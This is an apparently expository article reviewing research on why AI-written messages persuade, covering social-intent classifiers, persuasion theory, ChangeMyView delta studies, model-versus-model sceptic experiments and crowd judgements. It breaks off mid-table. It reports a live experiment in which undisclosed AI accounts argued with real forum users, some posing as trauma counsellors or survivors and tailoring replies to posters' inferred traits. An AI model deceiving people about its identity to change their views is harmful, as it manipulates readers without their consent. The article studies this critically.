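# Factual and social cues in the persuasiveness of AI messages

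## Facts, trust and status as features of a message

AI persuasion is the use of text from a language model to change what people think or do. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of writing to produce more of it. Researchers have tested AI persuasion in politics, marketing, public health, online shopping and charity appeals. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such experiments, found that these systems often persuade as well as people do, and sometimes better. It is harder to say why they persuade, because a message can contain facts, flattery, a trusting tone or appeals to credentials, and most real messages combine several of these.

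A small example helps to distinguish facts, trust and status. Suppose a town is considering lowering the speed limit on its residential streets from 50 km/h to 30, and a language model writes to a resident who opposes the change. The basic message is "The town should lower the limit to 30." Here are four ways to add to it.

| What the version adds | Added wording |
|---|---|
| Factual support | "Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from 50 takes nearly three times the braking distance of stopping from 30." |
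| A trust marker | "I understand your perspective, and on what your own street is like I would go by your judgement." |
| Status conferral | "Thank you for setting out your objections so clearly. Few people give their street this much thought." |
| A claim of expertise | "I have worked as a road engineer for twenty years." |

Factual support means facts, figures or evidence for a position, whether or not they are true. If the model had written "six times" instead of "three times", the sentence would be false but would still count as factual support. It would also still be a fact-checkable claim, a statement that someone could look into and find true or false. A trust marker is wording that shows reliance on, or respect for, another person's judgement. Status conferral expresses appreciation, gratitude or admiration towards the reader. The claim of expertise instead concerns source status,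 the standing or authority that the reader attributes to the speaker.

### Nine kinds of social intent

The terms "trust" and "status" come from a list that originally described relationships rather than sentences. In *Coloring in the Links*, Deri, Rappaz and colleagues (2018) wanted to describe social ties in more detail than "strong" or "weak". They reviewed the sociological and psychological literature, narrowed it to 19 influential articles, and drew eight dimensions from them: similarity, identity, knowledge, social support, trust, power, respect and romance. They then collected 220 distinct words from 100 online workers describing their own relationships, and asked another 100 to rate how well each word fits relationships in general. Words with similar patterns of ratings formed clusters. Two of the clusters, fun and conflict, matched none of the eight dimensions, so the list grew to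 ten. Knowledge, similarity and identity did not emerge from the workers' words and are based only on the literature.

Choi, Aiello and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships*, turned the list into a tool for labelling text. They collected 8,691 short sentences, mostly from Reddit, with a few hundred each from film scripts and the emails of the energy company Enron. Three people marked which dimensions each sentence conveyed, and a sentence counted as an example of a dimension if at least two of them chose it. The researchers then used these examples to train a separate classifier for each dimension, which scores how likely a new sentence is to express it. Later work on persuasion leaves out romance and uses the other nine. The table gives shortened definitions of these nine, with invented example sentences about the speed limit.

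| Dimension | What the wording expresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Exchange of ideas or information, teaching | "Braking distance grows with the square of speed." |
| Power | Control over what another person does or gets | "The council decides this, and you will have to comply." |
| Status | Appreciation, gratitude or admiration | "Thank you for setting out your objections so clearly." |
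| Trust | Willingness to rely on another's actions or judgement | "I would go by your judgement of your street." |
| Support | Emotional or practical help, companionship | "Losing time on every trip is miserable, and I'm sorry." |
| Similarity | Shared interests, motives or outlooks | "We both want an easy drive home." |
| Identity | Belonging to the same group | "We on the east side look after our own." |
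| Fun | Leisure, laughter, joy | "At 30 you can finally admire the garden gnomes." |
| Conflict | Contrast or diverging views | "You are wrong about this." |

Choi and colleagues evaluate their classifier with AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen sentence with a given dimension above a randomly chosen sentence without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Their best models reached 0.98 for fun, 0.86 for status, 0.82 for knowledge and 0.80 for trust; only identity scored lower, at 0.75. Findings about "trust" in large collections of text therefore rely on one of the classifier's weaker dimensions. Agreement between the human annotators was also only moderate (0.45, where 1 is perfect), and for 41% of the sentences no two of them chose the same dimension.

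A further limit, which matters more for facts, is that nobody asked the annotators whether a sentence was true. In the training data, sentences labelled as knowledge tended to be long and neutral in tone, with difficult vocabulary and hedging. A false statistic in sober prose should therefore score about as high as a true one.

The reason to expect social wording to matter in an argument comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose ideas *The language of opinion change on social media* (Monti, Aiello and colleagues, 2022) brought to this research. On this view, the meaning of an utterance depends not only on the sentence but also on what the speaker intends by it and how the listener reconstructs that intent. A speaker can say "The limit is 30 here" to inform a visitor, warn a friend or rebuke a neighbour. Philosophers call what a speaker does in saying something an illocutionary act,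 and its capacity to move the hearer illocutionary force. Habermas thought that people reach a common understanding through such acts, above all on the basis of "shared knowledge, mutual trust, and accord with one another". Monti and colleagues use the nine dimensions as a measurable proxy for the speaker's intent.

Applying Habermas's ideas to a language model is a large step. He distinguished speakers who want to reach an understanding from those who act strategically to get a result. Monti and colleagues can argue that a debating forum whose members ask to have their views challenged comes close to his ideal, but a model instructed to persuade someone looks more like a strategic speaker. The classifier detects wording in the model's output of the kind that people use to express trust or gratitude, and when the text comes from a machine, "trust" and "status" can safely refer only to such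 wording.

### Whose trust, whose status

In this research, status is the respect a speaker pays, and trust is the trust a speaker shows. These meanings differ from ordinary English, in which a message "with status" would come from someone important and a message "with trust" from someone reliable. Deri and colleagues illustrate respect by the relationship between a judge and a law clerk, seen from the clerk's side. A deferential letter from the clerk is high in status conferral but low in source status, the speaker's own standing. A curt note from the judge is the opposite.

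A message can also express trust in, or give status to, someone other than the reader. Monti and colleagues' examples of trust include "I believe what they're saying", which shows confidence in third parties mentioned in the argument. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), a study of AI-written replies to forum posts, illustrates status with a sentence expressing respect for servicemen.

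Researchers do not always distinguish trust in the speaker from the speaker's trust in the reader. When Deri and colleagues' workers described trust in a relationship, they offered words like "reliable" and "honest", which are qualities of the trusted person, and the definition has included those words ever since. Breum, Egdal and colleagues used them in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023). To produce arguments high in trust, they instructed a model to use "ethos" (the classical term for persuasion through the speaker's character), to emphasise honesty and reliability, and to stress its willingness to rely on the reader's judgement. If such an argument does well, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the speaker's professed honesty from that of the confidence placed in the reader.

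Expertise does not have its own row among the nine. The keywords for knowledge include "expertise" and "competent", those for power include "authority", and Choi and colleagues observed that lines scoring high on both tend to sound authoritative. A different, older line of research covers how credentials affect a message's persuasiveness.

### Two routes to a changed opinion

By the 1970s psychologists had run many experiments on persuasion but agreed on few general results. Expert speakers raised agreement in some studies, made no difference in others, and lowered it in a few. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, proposed that the findings conflicted because the studies had mixed two processes. "Elaboration" is their word for careful thought about the information relevant to an issue. People who are motivated and able to think this carefully weigh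 the arguments, and if they change their opinion, they do so by the central route. People who lack the motivation or the ability tend to rely on a cue, such as an attractive speaker, an expert source or the number of arguments, and follow the peripheral route. The two routes are the ends of a continuum in how much people think about a message.

The number of arguments in a message is hard to classify, because people can notice that there are many without thinking about any of them. Chaiken (1980) found that people with a personal stake in an issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whatever they thought of the speaker, while people without a stake responded to a likable speaker and not to the number of arguments. The people with a stake seem to have reasoned about the message while the others relied on a shortcut, but those with a stake may also have responded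 only to the number of arguments.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, raised this objection and designed an experiment around it. They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the chancellor was collecting policy proposals, and asked them to rate recordings for broadcast quality. Every student heard the same man argue that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Three things varied:

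- The exam would start the following year, which would affect the students, or in ten years, which would not.
- The proposal came from a commission under a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.
- The arguments were strong, with statistics and other data (exams had reversed a fall in test scores elsewhere), or weak, with opinions and anecdotes (a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious post).

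Each version contained eight arguments and was the same length, so listeners could not tell the versions apart by counting arguments. The table shows average agreement in standardised scores, where higher is more favourable. Another 18 students, who gave their opinion without hearing any message, averaged −0.18.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, expert | 0.64 | 0.40 |
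| Strong, non-expert | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, expert | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, non-expert | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students who faced the exam, strong arguments raised agreement by more than a full point compared with weak ones, while the expert source raised it by 0.03 or 0.20, depending on the arguments. The expert source raised agreement by 0.52 or 0.89 among students who would have left long before the exam, and the effect of argument strength was no longer statistically significant in that group.

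The pattern is neat, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. Each condition had only about 18 students, and the finding that expertise mattered more at low relevance was barely statistically significant. Only the two groups that faced the exam and heard strong arguments differed reliably from the students who heard no message. The expert source alone never produced a reliable gain over hearing no message, and part of the difference between sources may come from students reacting against the high-school class.

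"Strong" is also loosely defined here. The researchers picked the strong arguments because earlier students had reacted to them with favourable thoughts, which comes close to defining a good argument as one that people like. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, object that this line of work does not separate how desirable a promised outcome is from how probable the argument makes it. Statistics bear mainly on the probability. The 1981 result therefore supports the claim that involved listeners respond to the content of arguments, but it does not isolate the contribution of the data. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, goes further and prefers a different model, in which mental capacity is elastic and a listener can weigh the evidence while still noticing the expert.

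In the 1981 experiment, the strength of the arguments affected how qualified the speaker seemed more than the source of the message did. Petty and colleagues asked students to rate his qualifications on a scale from 1 to 11. The Princeton commission scored 6.8 and the high-school class 5.7. Students who heard strong arguments rated the speaker 7.6, while those who heard weak ones rated him 4.9.

A fact can persuade in at least two ways. Suppose a message arguing for a lower speed limit explains how braking distance depends on speed. One resident thinks through what happens when a child runs out in front of a car, and sees the braking distance as a reason to want a lower limit. Another skims the same sentence, notices that it sounds technical, concludes that the writer must know about roads, and agrees. Several facts can work in the second way even more easily than one. *Access to attitude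 relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites an experiment in which people who apparently relied on shortcuts agreed more with a message of nine arguments than with one of three. A correlation between the number of facts in a text and its success is therefore compatible with either explanation.

Courtesy also fits Petty and Cacioppo's model, in which a feature of a message can act as an argument, act as a cue, or change how much and in what direction people think. Thanking the resident is not an argument about braking, but it might act as a cue by making the writer likable. Or it might make the resident more willing to consider the argument that follows, which would help a good argument and could reveal the flaws in a poor one.

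### Judgement, opinion and action

"Persuasive" can refer to three different results, and studies often conflate them. The first is perceived persuasiveness, a judgement about the message. Breum and colleagues showed people pairs of AI-written arguments about climate change and asked which was more convincing. People favoured arguments built on knowledge. Dönmez and Falenska asked judges to predict which reply would be more likely to change the view of the person who wrote the original post. Judges can find an argument convincing because it states well what they already believed, and they can be wrong about what persuades other people.

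Researchers usually measure a change of opinion by comparing people who received a message with a control group who did not. Both groups state their views on, for example, a scale from 0 to 100. If residents who read the message about the speed limit average 58 in support and the control group averages 52, the persuasive effect is 6 points. This is an average, so it could come from a few residents changing their minds completely or from most of them shifting a little.

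Action is what the resident does afterwards, such as signing the petition, turning up at the council meeting or driving at 30. Noels and colleagues separate direct outcomes of persuasion from proxies for it, but their category for behaviour includes both what people intend to do and what they do. Whether a changed opinion leads to action may depend on how it changed. According to Petty and Cacioppo, opinions that people form by weighing arguments last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than opinions that rest on cues. If they are right, two messages could each move opinion in the town by 6 points but bring very different numbers of people to the council meeting.

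## What changed minds in recorded online debates

ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The poster must explain the opinion in at least 500 characters, and anyone who replies directly to the post must challenge some part of it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (Δ) and explains how and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and keeps a leaderboard.

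Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) argue in *Winning Arguments* that deltas are a useful record of persuasion because the person whose view changed awards them to a particular argument rather than to the discussion as a whole. Several people also try to change the same poster's mind about the same opinion, so researchers can compare a reply that worked with one that did not. Any user of the forum can award a delta (The Next Web, 2019), but Tan and colleagues counted only those from the original poster. A delta is closer to a change of opinion than to a judgement about a message, but it is still the poster's own report, and there is no control group of posters who read no replies.

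One example concerns speed limits. The poster thought people should be allowed to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. One reply asked who would decide what counts as reckless, and how a court would assign blame after a crash. Another described coming up behind a car doing 40 mph when everyone else is doing 65, with barely any time to react. The second reply won the delta. It was the longer of the two and contained no statistics or sources.

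Tan and colleagues collected 3,456 such pairs. They matched each line of argument that had won a delta with the unsuccessful one in the same discussion whose opening reply shared the most vocabulary with it. Choosing the longer reply identified the winner in about 60% of new pairs. Successful replies also contained more links, and this difference remained when the researchers cut the longer reply to the length of the shorter one. A link is a countable sign that the writer offered evidence, though it does not guarantee a fact. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compares the forum's top delta earners with equally active users and finds that the top earners more often gave external evidence, but they also wrote longer comments, used more moral reasoning and argued back and forth more.

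### Reading an odds ratio

The studies that look for social intent in these debates report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose 30% of successful comments and 20% of unsuccessful ones contain some feature. The odds of the feature are the share of comments with it divided by the share without it:

- Successful comments: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43
- Unsuccessful comments: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
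- Odds ratio: (0.30 / 0.70) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 1.71

Successful comments have 71% higher odds of containing the feature, but are only 50% more likely to contain it (30% versus 20%).

An odds ratio of 1.84 means 84% higher odds, not "84% more likely", although Dönmez and Falenska interpret it that way in a footnote. If 20% of unsuccessful comments have a feature, their odds of having it are 0.25. Multiplying by 1.84 gives odds of 0.46 for successful comments, or a share of about 31.5% (0.46 / 1.46). Successful comments would then be 58% more likely to have the feature.

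The answer is different for a comment's chance of winning a delta, because deltas are rare. If 1% of 100,000 comments win one, and the feature still appears in 30% of the successful comments and 20% of the unsuccessful ones, then 20,100 comments have the feature and 300 of them (1.49%) succeed. Of the 79,900 without it, 700 (0.88%) succeed. Comments with the feature are therefore 1.70 times as likely to succeed, which is close to the odds ratio, and the difference is about six deltas per thousand comments.

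### Social intent in 3.7 million comments

Monti and colleagues studied 46,046 ChangeMyView posts on political and social issues. The posts had drawn 3.69 million comments, of which 38,165, about 1%, had won a delta. The researchers ran the classifier for the social dimensions on every sentence and gave each comment the score of its highest-scoring sentence. A comment counted as expressing a dimension if its score was in the top 15%. Longer comments have more chances to contain a high-scoring sentence, so the researchers gave them less weight. The published ratios therefore compare weighted averages rather than plain shares, which makes conversions like the ones above approximate.

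Knowledge had the highest odds ratio, at 2.19, followed by similarity at 1.80 and trust at 1.65. Comments that expressed none of the dimensions had a ratio of 0.23, so they were much more common among the comments that failed to change minds.

Comments often express several dimensions at once, so knowledge might look effective only because it tends to appear alongside something else. Monti and colleagues therefore also fitted a regression, which estimates each dimension's association with success while holding the other dimensions and the comment's positive or negative tone constant. They dropped fun, which had no significant association. The table shows the results for the remaining dimensions.

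| Dimension | Odds ratio for winning a delta |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.22 |
| Trust | 1.14 |
| Similarity | 1.11 |
| Power | 1.10 |
| Support | 1.10 |
| Identity | 1.09 |
| Conflict | 1.02 |
| Status | 0.93 |

These numbers are best compared with one another, not with the 2.19 above, because the size of a regression ratio depends on the scale of the variable. Knowledge still ranks first, but the model explains very little of the variation in who wins a delta. Its adjusted pseudo-R², a measure of fit on which 0 means the variables explain nothing, was 0.016, compared with 0.003 for a model with tone alone. Monti and colleagues list argument quality, the author's reputation and the topic among the influences they did not measure.

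Monti and colleagues suggest that praise, which conveys status, goes with failure because people who praise the poster often agree with them and are not trying to change anyone's view. This is plausible, since only direct replies have to challenge the post, but it means that the unsuccessful group contains many comments that were never attempts at persuasion, such as agreement, jokes and asides. Some of the advantage of knowledge, and probably much of the disadvantage of expressing nothing, may therefore reflect the difference between arguments and passing remarks. Tan and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing replies of at least 50 words that used similar vocabulary, and links still went with success.

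No one assigned the wording of the replies at random, either. Monti and colleagues argue that posters do not choose who answers them, and that readers on the forum react to little besides the text. But commenters choose which posts to answer and how. For example, a road engineer who sees a mistake in a post about speed limits will write a reply full of facts, and the reply may succeed because the poster was plainly wrong. Tan and colleagues, who worked with the same kind of data, declined to make causal claims.

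The delta is a coarse measure. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes posters who abandon their opinion, posters who qualify it, and posters who concede a good point without really changing their mind. A delta can mean any of these, and smaller shifts may go unrecorded. Posters are also unusual because they chose a forum where their opinions would be challenged. The rules may favour facts too, because posters have to explain why their view changed, and it is easier to cite a new fact than to say that the other person was nice.

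### Answering in kind

Monti and colleagues also tested whether the most persuasive wording depends on the post. They counted how often each pairing of post and comment dimensions occurred, then shuffled the comments among the posts to estimate how often it would occur by chance. For five of the dimensions, successful comments tended to express the same intent as the post. When a post appealed to power, for example, a comment that also appealed to power was 22% more likely to win a delta by their measure. Comments that expressed status (−14%) or knowledge (−12%) did worse than usual in reply to such posts. Knowledge worked best in reply to posts that stated an opinion plainly, without a strong social intent.

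Monti and colleagues relate the pattern to reciprocity, the norm that people return in kind what they receive. But the matching replies might succeed simply because they are relevant. A post about what the state may force people to do is likely to score high on power, and so is any reply that sticks to the subject. Repeating the poster's vocabulary does not seem to explain the success, since Tan and colleagues found that successful replies shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the post than unsuccessful ones did.

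Dönmez and Falenska repeated the analysis on Tan and colleagues' older collection of posts and found matching for three dimensions (power, knowledge and similarity) instead of five. Because they used the same forum and classifier, this is more a check on the calculation than an independent test.

### Replies from three language models

The study mainly aimed to learn how language models argue when nobody tells them which social intent to express. Its debate data covered 13,504 political and social posts with 864,890 comments, including 7,254 counted as successful. All the comments date from before 2016, so people wrote them. The results for these comments resembled the earlier ones. Successful comments had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than unsuccessful ones, and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity.

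Dönmez and Falenska then gave the posts to GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, three models that are now several generations old. They added a sentence to each post telling the model that it had one chance to change the poster's view. Each model wrote one reply per post.

Nearly all the models' replies contained trust markers, often in an opening such as "I understand your perspective". In the successful human comments, trust was the second least frequent dimension. Every model reply expressed at least one of the nine dimensions, and some expressed as many as six, while about 23% of human comments expressed none. The table compares the models' replies with the successful human comments on the dimensions other than trust.

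| Dimension | Odds in model replies relative to successful human comments |
|---|---|
| Support | 6.5 |
| Status | 2.6 |
| Power | 2.2 |
| Conflict | 2.0 |
| Identity | 1.7 |
| Fun | 1.7 |
| Similarity | 0.61 |
| Knowledge | 0.53 |

The models had lower odds than successful human comments of expressing the two dimensions that distinguished those comments from unsuccessful ones, by 47% for knowledge and 39% for similarity. For knowledge, the models had about the same odds as unsuccessful human comments. Successful comments had 1.84 times the odds of unsuccessful ones, and the models had 0.53 times the odds of successful ones, which multiplies to 0.98. In a separate comparison in the appendix, the models also differed only minimally from forum comments in general, except in trust and in the share of texts that expressed no dimension.

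The same arithmetic conflicts with an earlier finding about support. If the models had over six times the odds of expressing support that successful comments had, but about the same odds as comments in general, then successful comments must have contained far less support than the rest. Monti and colleagues found that they contained slightly more. Dönmez and Falenska attribute the differences from the earlier study to a different selection of posts, but a reversal this large is a reason not to rely on the ratios for the lesser dimensions.

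The finding about trust also needs care because each text takes the score of its highest-scoring sentence. A single polite opening can therefore mark a whole reply as expressing trust, regardless of what follows. The near-universal trust could amount to one stock sentence per reply, which is still a real difference in wording but a much smaller one than "the models consistently express trust" suggests.

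GPT-3.5-turbo's replies were more likely than successful human comments to answer posts in kind, meeting support with support, knowledge with knowledge, and similarity with similarity. Dönmez and Falenska suggest that this may make its replies as convincing as human ones, or more so. Their suggestion holds only if answering in kind causes people to change their opinions, which the forum data do not establish.

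### Guessing what would change another person's mind

Dönmez and Falenska could no longer ask the original posters, so they recruited 40 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) living in the United States. For each comparison, the workers saw a post and two replies in random order, one from GPT-3.5-turbo and one from the study's set of successful human comments. They said whether they agreed with the post and with each reply, then chose the reply "more likely to change the opinion holder's view". Three workers judged each of the 100 comparisons.

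The majority of workers picked the GPT-3.5 reply in 83 of the 100 cases. Their agreement was high, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The comparisons came in four equal groups. The human comment expressed either knowledge or trust, and the GPT-3.5 reply expressed either trust alone or trust with knowledge. Workers mostly chose the GPT-3.5 reply, at about the same rate in every group, including the one where the human comment expressed knowledge and the reply expressed only trust. This is weak evidence against the importance of facts, because each group contained only 25 comparisons, too few to detect a modest effect, and the label "knowledge" describes how a text sounds, not how good its evidence is. The test also cannot show whether expressing trust helped, hurt or made no difference to the GPT-3.5 replies, because all of them expressed it.

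The workers' own opinions explain part of the result. They chose the model's reply in 31 of the 33 comparisons where they agreed only with that reply, and the human comment in 6 of the 9 where they agreed only with the human. But they also chose the model in 49 of the 58 comparisons where they agreed with both replies or with neither, so something other than agreement influenced their choices, at least as far as a yes-or-no question can measure agreement.

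The quality of the prose may explain the result of the crowd test. Forum comments vary widely in length, while the model wrote complete, self-contained answers of up to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) found that AI and human comments on ChangeMyView differed enough in argument and language for a simple program to tell them apart. The replies that workers compared therefore differed in far more than knowledge and trust. Dönmez and Falenska also counted a commenter's earlier messages in a thread as successful if the poster awarded a delta later in the exchange. Some of the human texts may thus have been single turns from longer conversations, which put them at a disadvantage because the workers didn't see the rest.

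Above all, the workers were guessing what would persuade someone else. The human comments in the test came from exchanges that had actually changed the poster's view, but nobody knows whether the GPT-3.5 replies would have done so. The result is strong evidence about perceived persuasiveness, but it does not measure persuasive effect or prove that the workers guessed wrong.

### AI comments in live debates

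A University of Zurich team put AI-written comments in front of real posters without telling them. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short summary of the experiment that was not peer-reviewed, the team commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025, randomly assigning each post to one of three kinds of reply. The table shows the share of each kind that won a delta.

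| Reply | Won a delta |
|---|---|
| Written from the post alone | 17% |
| Adapted to the poster's inferred age, gender, politics and other traits | 18% |
| Written by a model trained further on comments that had won deltas | 9% |
| Direct human replies, for comparison | 3% |

AI arguments earned real deltas, the awards posters give to replies that change their minds, at a much higher rate than human replies did. The comparison favors the AI, however, because the system wrote sixteen drafts for each post and another model chose the best, whereas the human figure includes every hasty reply. The team also had to discard more than half the posts because they had been deleted. Still, the AI replies written from the post alone would have ranked above about 98% of the forum's regular commenters, so careless human replies are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

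The model specially trained on successful forum comments did about half as well as models without such training. Its writing may have been worse, since the other replies drew on a mixture of three models and its replies did not. But the features that distinguish people's winning comments may also differ from those that make an AI reply succeed, in which case the forum records would be less useful for understanding AI persuasion.

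It is impossible to say which features did help. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators released after a public outcry. It found references to outside sources, such as laws and research reports, in 74.8% of them and appeals to personal experience in 64.7%. In 72.6%, the writer conceded a point or agreed with part of what the other person had said, although nearly all the comments also disagreed. The writer claimed an identity in 42.9%, and some accounts presented themselves as trauma counsellors or trauma survivors. The released comments do not show which model or which of the three conditions produced them. A poster who gave a delta to an invented counsellor may have been responding to the cited studies, the courteous concession or the claimed identity.

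## Which AI-written arguments people judge more convincing

Researchers can have a language model write the same case several times, once with facts, once with praise for the reader and once with expressions of trust, and so compare these features more cleanly than they could with forum records. Breum and colleagues did this for climate change. They tried the arguments on a second language model that played a sceptic, then asked people which were more convincing.

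### One model argues and another plays the sceptic

Both models were copies of Llama-2-70B-chat, an openly available model from 2023. Breum and colleagues told the first copy that it had one chance to convince a climate change sceptic that climate change is real, and told the second to be the sceptic. Every conversation followed the same five steps:

1. The sceptic opens with the fixed line "Climate change is a hoax".
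2. The first model writes one argument.
3. The sceptic writes a reply.
4. A fixed question follows: is the sceptic now convinced that climate change is real and caused by human actions?
5. The sceptic answers yes or no and explains why.

Breum and colleagues gave the first model no advice on how to argue in the baseline condition. In each of the other nine conditions, they added a few sentences about one social dimension to its instructions. For knowledge, the arguments had to be "logical and based on facts", and the model had to "teach me about the dangers of climate change". For trust, it had to "create a mutual trust between us". For status, it had to "show admiration and appreciation and be respectful". The sceptic had one of three levels of stubbornness, from "not entirely sure climate change is real" to "difficult to convince". The researchers ran each combination of condition and stubbornness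 100 times, for a total of 3,000 conversations. The table shows the results for the middle level of stubbornness.

| Dimension in the instructions | How often the sceptic gave in |
|---|---|
| Trust | More than half the time |
| Support | More than half the time |
| Status | About 40% |
| Knowledge | Fourth, behind status |
| Fun, similarity | Less often than for knowledge |
| Power | About as often as for the baseline |
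| Identity, conflict | Less often than for the baseline |

With 100 conversations per condition, a rate of 40% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the order of neighbouring rows could easily change if the study were repeated.

More stubborn sceptics gave in less often. The average rate fell by 48% from the mildest sceptic to the middle one and by a further 73% from the middle one to the most stubborn, who gave in about a seventh as often as the mildest. The dimensions ranked much the same at each level, except that knowledge and similarity did notably worse against the most stubborn sceptic.

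Breum and colleagues take the effect of stubbornness as a sign that such agents can imitate human persuasion. A simpler explanation is that the models followed their instructions, since a model told to be difficult to convince should answer "no" more often. The meaning of a "yes" is also unclear. Llama-2's training data included a great deal about the climate, so a factual argument could hardly have given it much new information, and a changed answer may only show that it had stopped playing its assigned role. A "yes" to a friendly message may just be a friendly reply. Breum and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what leads the agents to signal a change of opinion.

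### People choose between two arguments

The human judges, crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw two of the AI-written arguments side by side, in random order, and picked the more convincing one. The two arguments came from different conditions, such as knowledge and status, and ten workers judged each pair. After removing 16 people who did not meet the quality standards, Breum and colleagues had 2,016 judgements. Agreement between the workers was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

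To turn the choices into a ranking, Breum and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each kind of argument a strength, a positive number p, and assumes that the probability of argument i beating argument j is

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowledge has a strength of 0.4 and status 0.2. A judge then picks the knowledge argument over the status argument with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two times in three. If conflict has a strength of 0.1, the judge also picks status over conflict two times in three, and picks knowledge over conflict with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or four times in five. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 would give the same predictions, because only the ratios matter. Researchers estimate the strengths by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the judges' actual choices most probable.

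The model describes each kind of argument with a single number, so if the odds are 2 to 1 for knowledge against status and 2 to 1 for status against conflict, they must be 4 to 1 for knowledge against conflict. Real preferences may not follow this pattern. The strengths are also relative to the arguments being compared, so the best of a poor set would score high even if it convinced nobody.

People found arguments based on knowledge the most convincing by a wide margin. Status, trust and support followed, with fun, similarity, identity and conflict below them. The same four dimensions had also been the best at persuading the model sceptic, but trust and support had persuaded it most often. Knowledge also ranked first among the comments that changed minds on ChangeMyView, but status did badly there, so the settings agree only partly.

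Breum and colleagues left power out of the human test because the classifier for social dimensions could not distinguish the power arguments from the baseline. Power was the only dimension whose instructions told the model to assert its authority, so the ranking does not show whether people find an authoritative tone more convincing than facts.

### How much weight the preference for facts can bear

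Climate change is a topic that favours factual arguments. The first model had to show that climate change is real, which evidence can settle, and the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. Whether a town should lower its speed limit, by contrast, depends partly on evidence about braking distances and partly on how much people mind driving slowly. Facts might be less persuasive on a question of that kind, but Breum and colleagues tested only climate change.

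The judges were also bystanders, since the arguments addressed a sceptic and the judges were not selected for scepticism. A worker who already accepts that the climate is changing can recognise a well-supported case without having to change their mind. Social wording is at a particular disadvantage here, because a compliment such as "I admire how carefully you have thought about this" applies only to the person addressed and may look like padding or flattery to a bystander, whereas a fact about sea levels is the same for every reader. The comparison could therefore underestimate the effect of trust and status on the intended reader.

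There was no condition without facts, because Llama-2 tended to argue factually by default. Breum and colleagues compared the texts by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two texts have the same profile in the social-dimensions classifier. The baseline arguments scored 0.95 against the knowledge arguments and between 0.60 and 0.77 against every other kind. Telling the model to use facts therefore barely changed how it argued, while telling it to be admiring or funny changed it more. People may have found the knowledge arguments more convincing partly because the other instructions made the arguments worse. An experiment to isolate the effect of praise would have to use the same facts in two versions of an argument and add praise to one.

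The selection of arguments may also have favoured the knowledge arguments. Judges saw only arguments that had persuaded the model sceptic. At the middle level of stubbornness, more than half of the trust arguments persuaded it, but a smaller share of the knowledge arguments did. If the sceptic's answers reflect the quality of an argument at all, the knowledge arguments that reached the judges had been selected more strictly for quality.

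The size of the margin is less reliable than the order. For the published ranking, Breum and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least 80% of the judges agreed, which removes the close results. Suppose ten judges compare five pairs of knowledge and status arguments, and 9, 8, 6, 5 and 5 of them choose knowledge. Over all five pairs, knowledge gets 33 of 50 choices, a ratio of about 2 to 1. If only the two clearest pairs count, it gets 17 of 20, a ratio of nearly 6 to 1. When they varied the cut-off between 50% and 90%, the order hardly changed, except that the baseline fell and trust rose.

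Length is another possible explanation. The dimensions that did best with the model sceptic also had longer arguments, and within each dimension the successful arguments were slightly longer than the unsuccessful ones. The quality checks could also have favoured content over tone. Breum and colleagues added 10% more pairs, each with a baseline argument and a deliberately weak or invalid one, and excluded workers who chose wrongly in more than a quarter of them. This catches inattentive workers, but it also removes anyone who pays attention mainly to tone. Few workers failed, so the effect is probably small.

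The number of texts matters more than the number of judgements, and each combination of two dimensions appeared in only five pairs of arguments, all written by one model. The ranking is good evidence that people who compare arguments about the climate prefer the factual ones, but much weaker evidence that facts would do more than trust or praise to change a sceptic's mind.

### What readers think of the author

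Knowing which of two arguments a reader chose does not explain why they chose it. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, asked readers for their impressions of the author and measured their opinions before and after reading. The messages were about 200 words long and were written by ordinary people or by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, models available in late 2022. In one experiment, the messages argued for a ban on smoking in public places, and the most persuasive human writer won $100. In another, they argued for a ban on assault weapons. A control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

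About 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it. But compared with readers of the human messages, readers of the AI messages rated the author as better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories. The differences in anger and storytelling were about twice as large or more than those in information and logic. The two groups rated the authors as about equally warm, moral and authentic.

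Being seen as more factual brought no clear advantage in persuasion. The table shows how much each kind of message raised support compared with the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Proposal | AI messages | Human messages |
|---|---|---|
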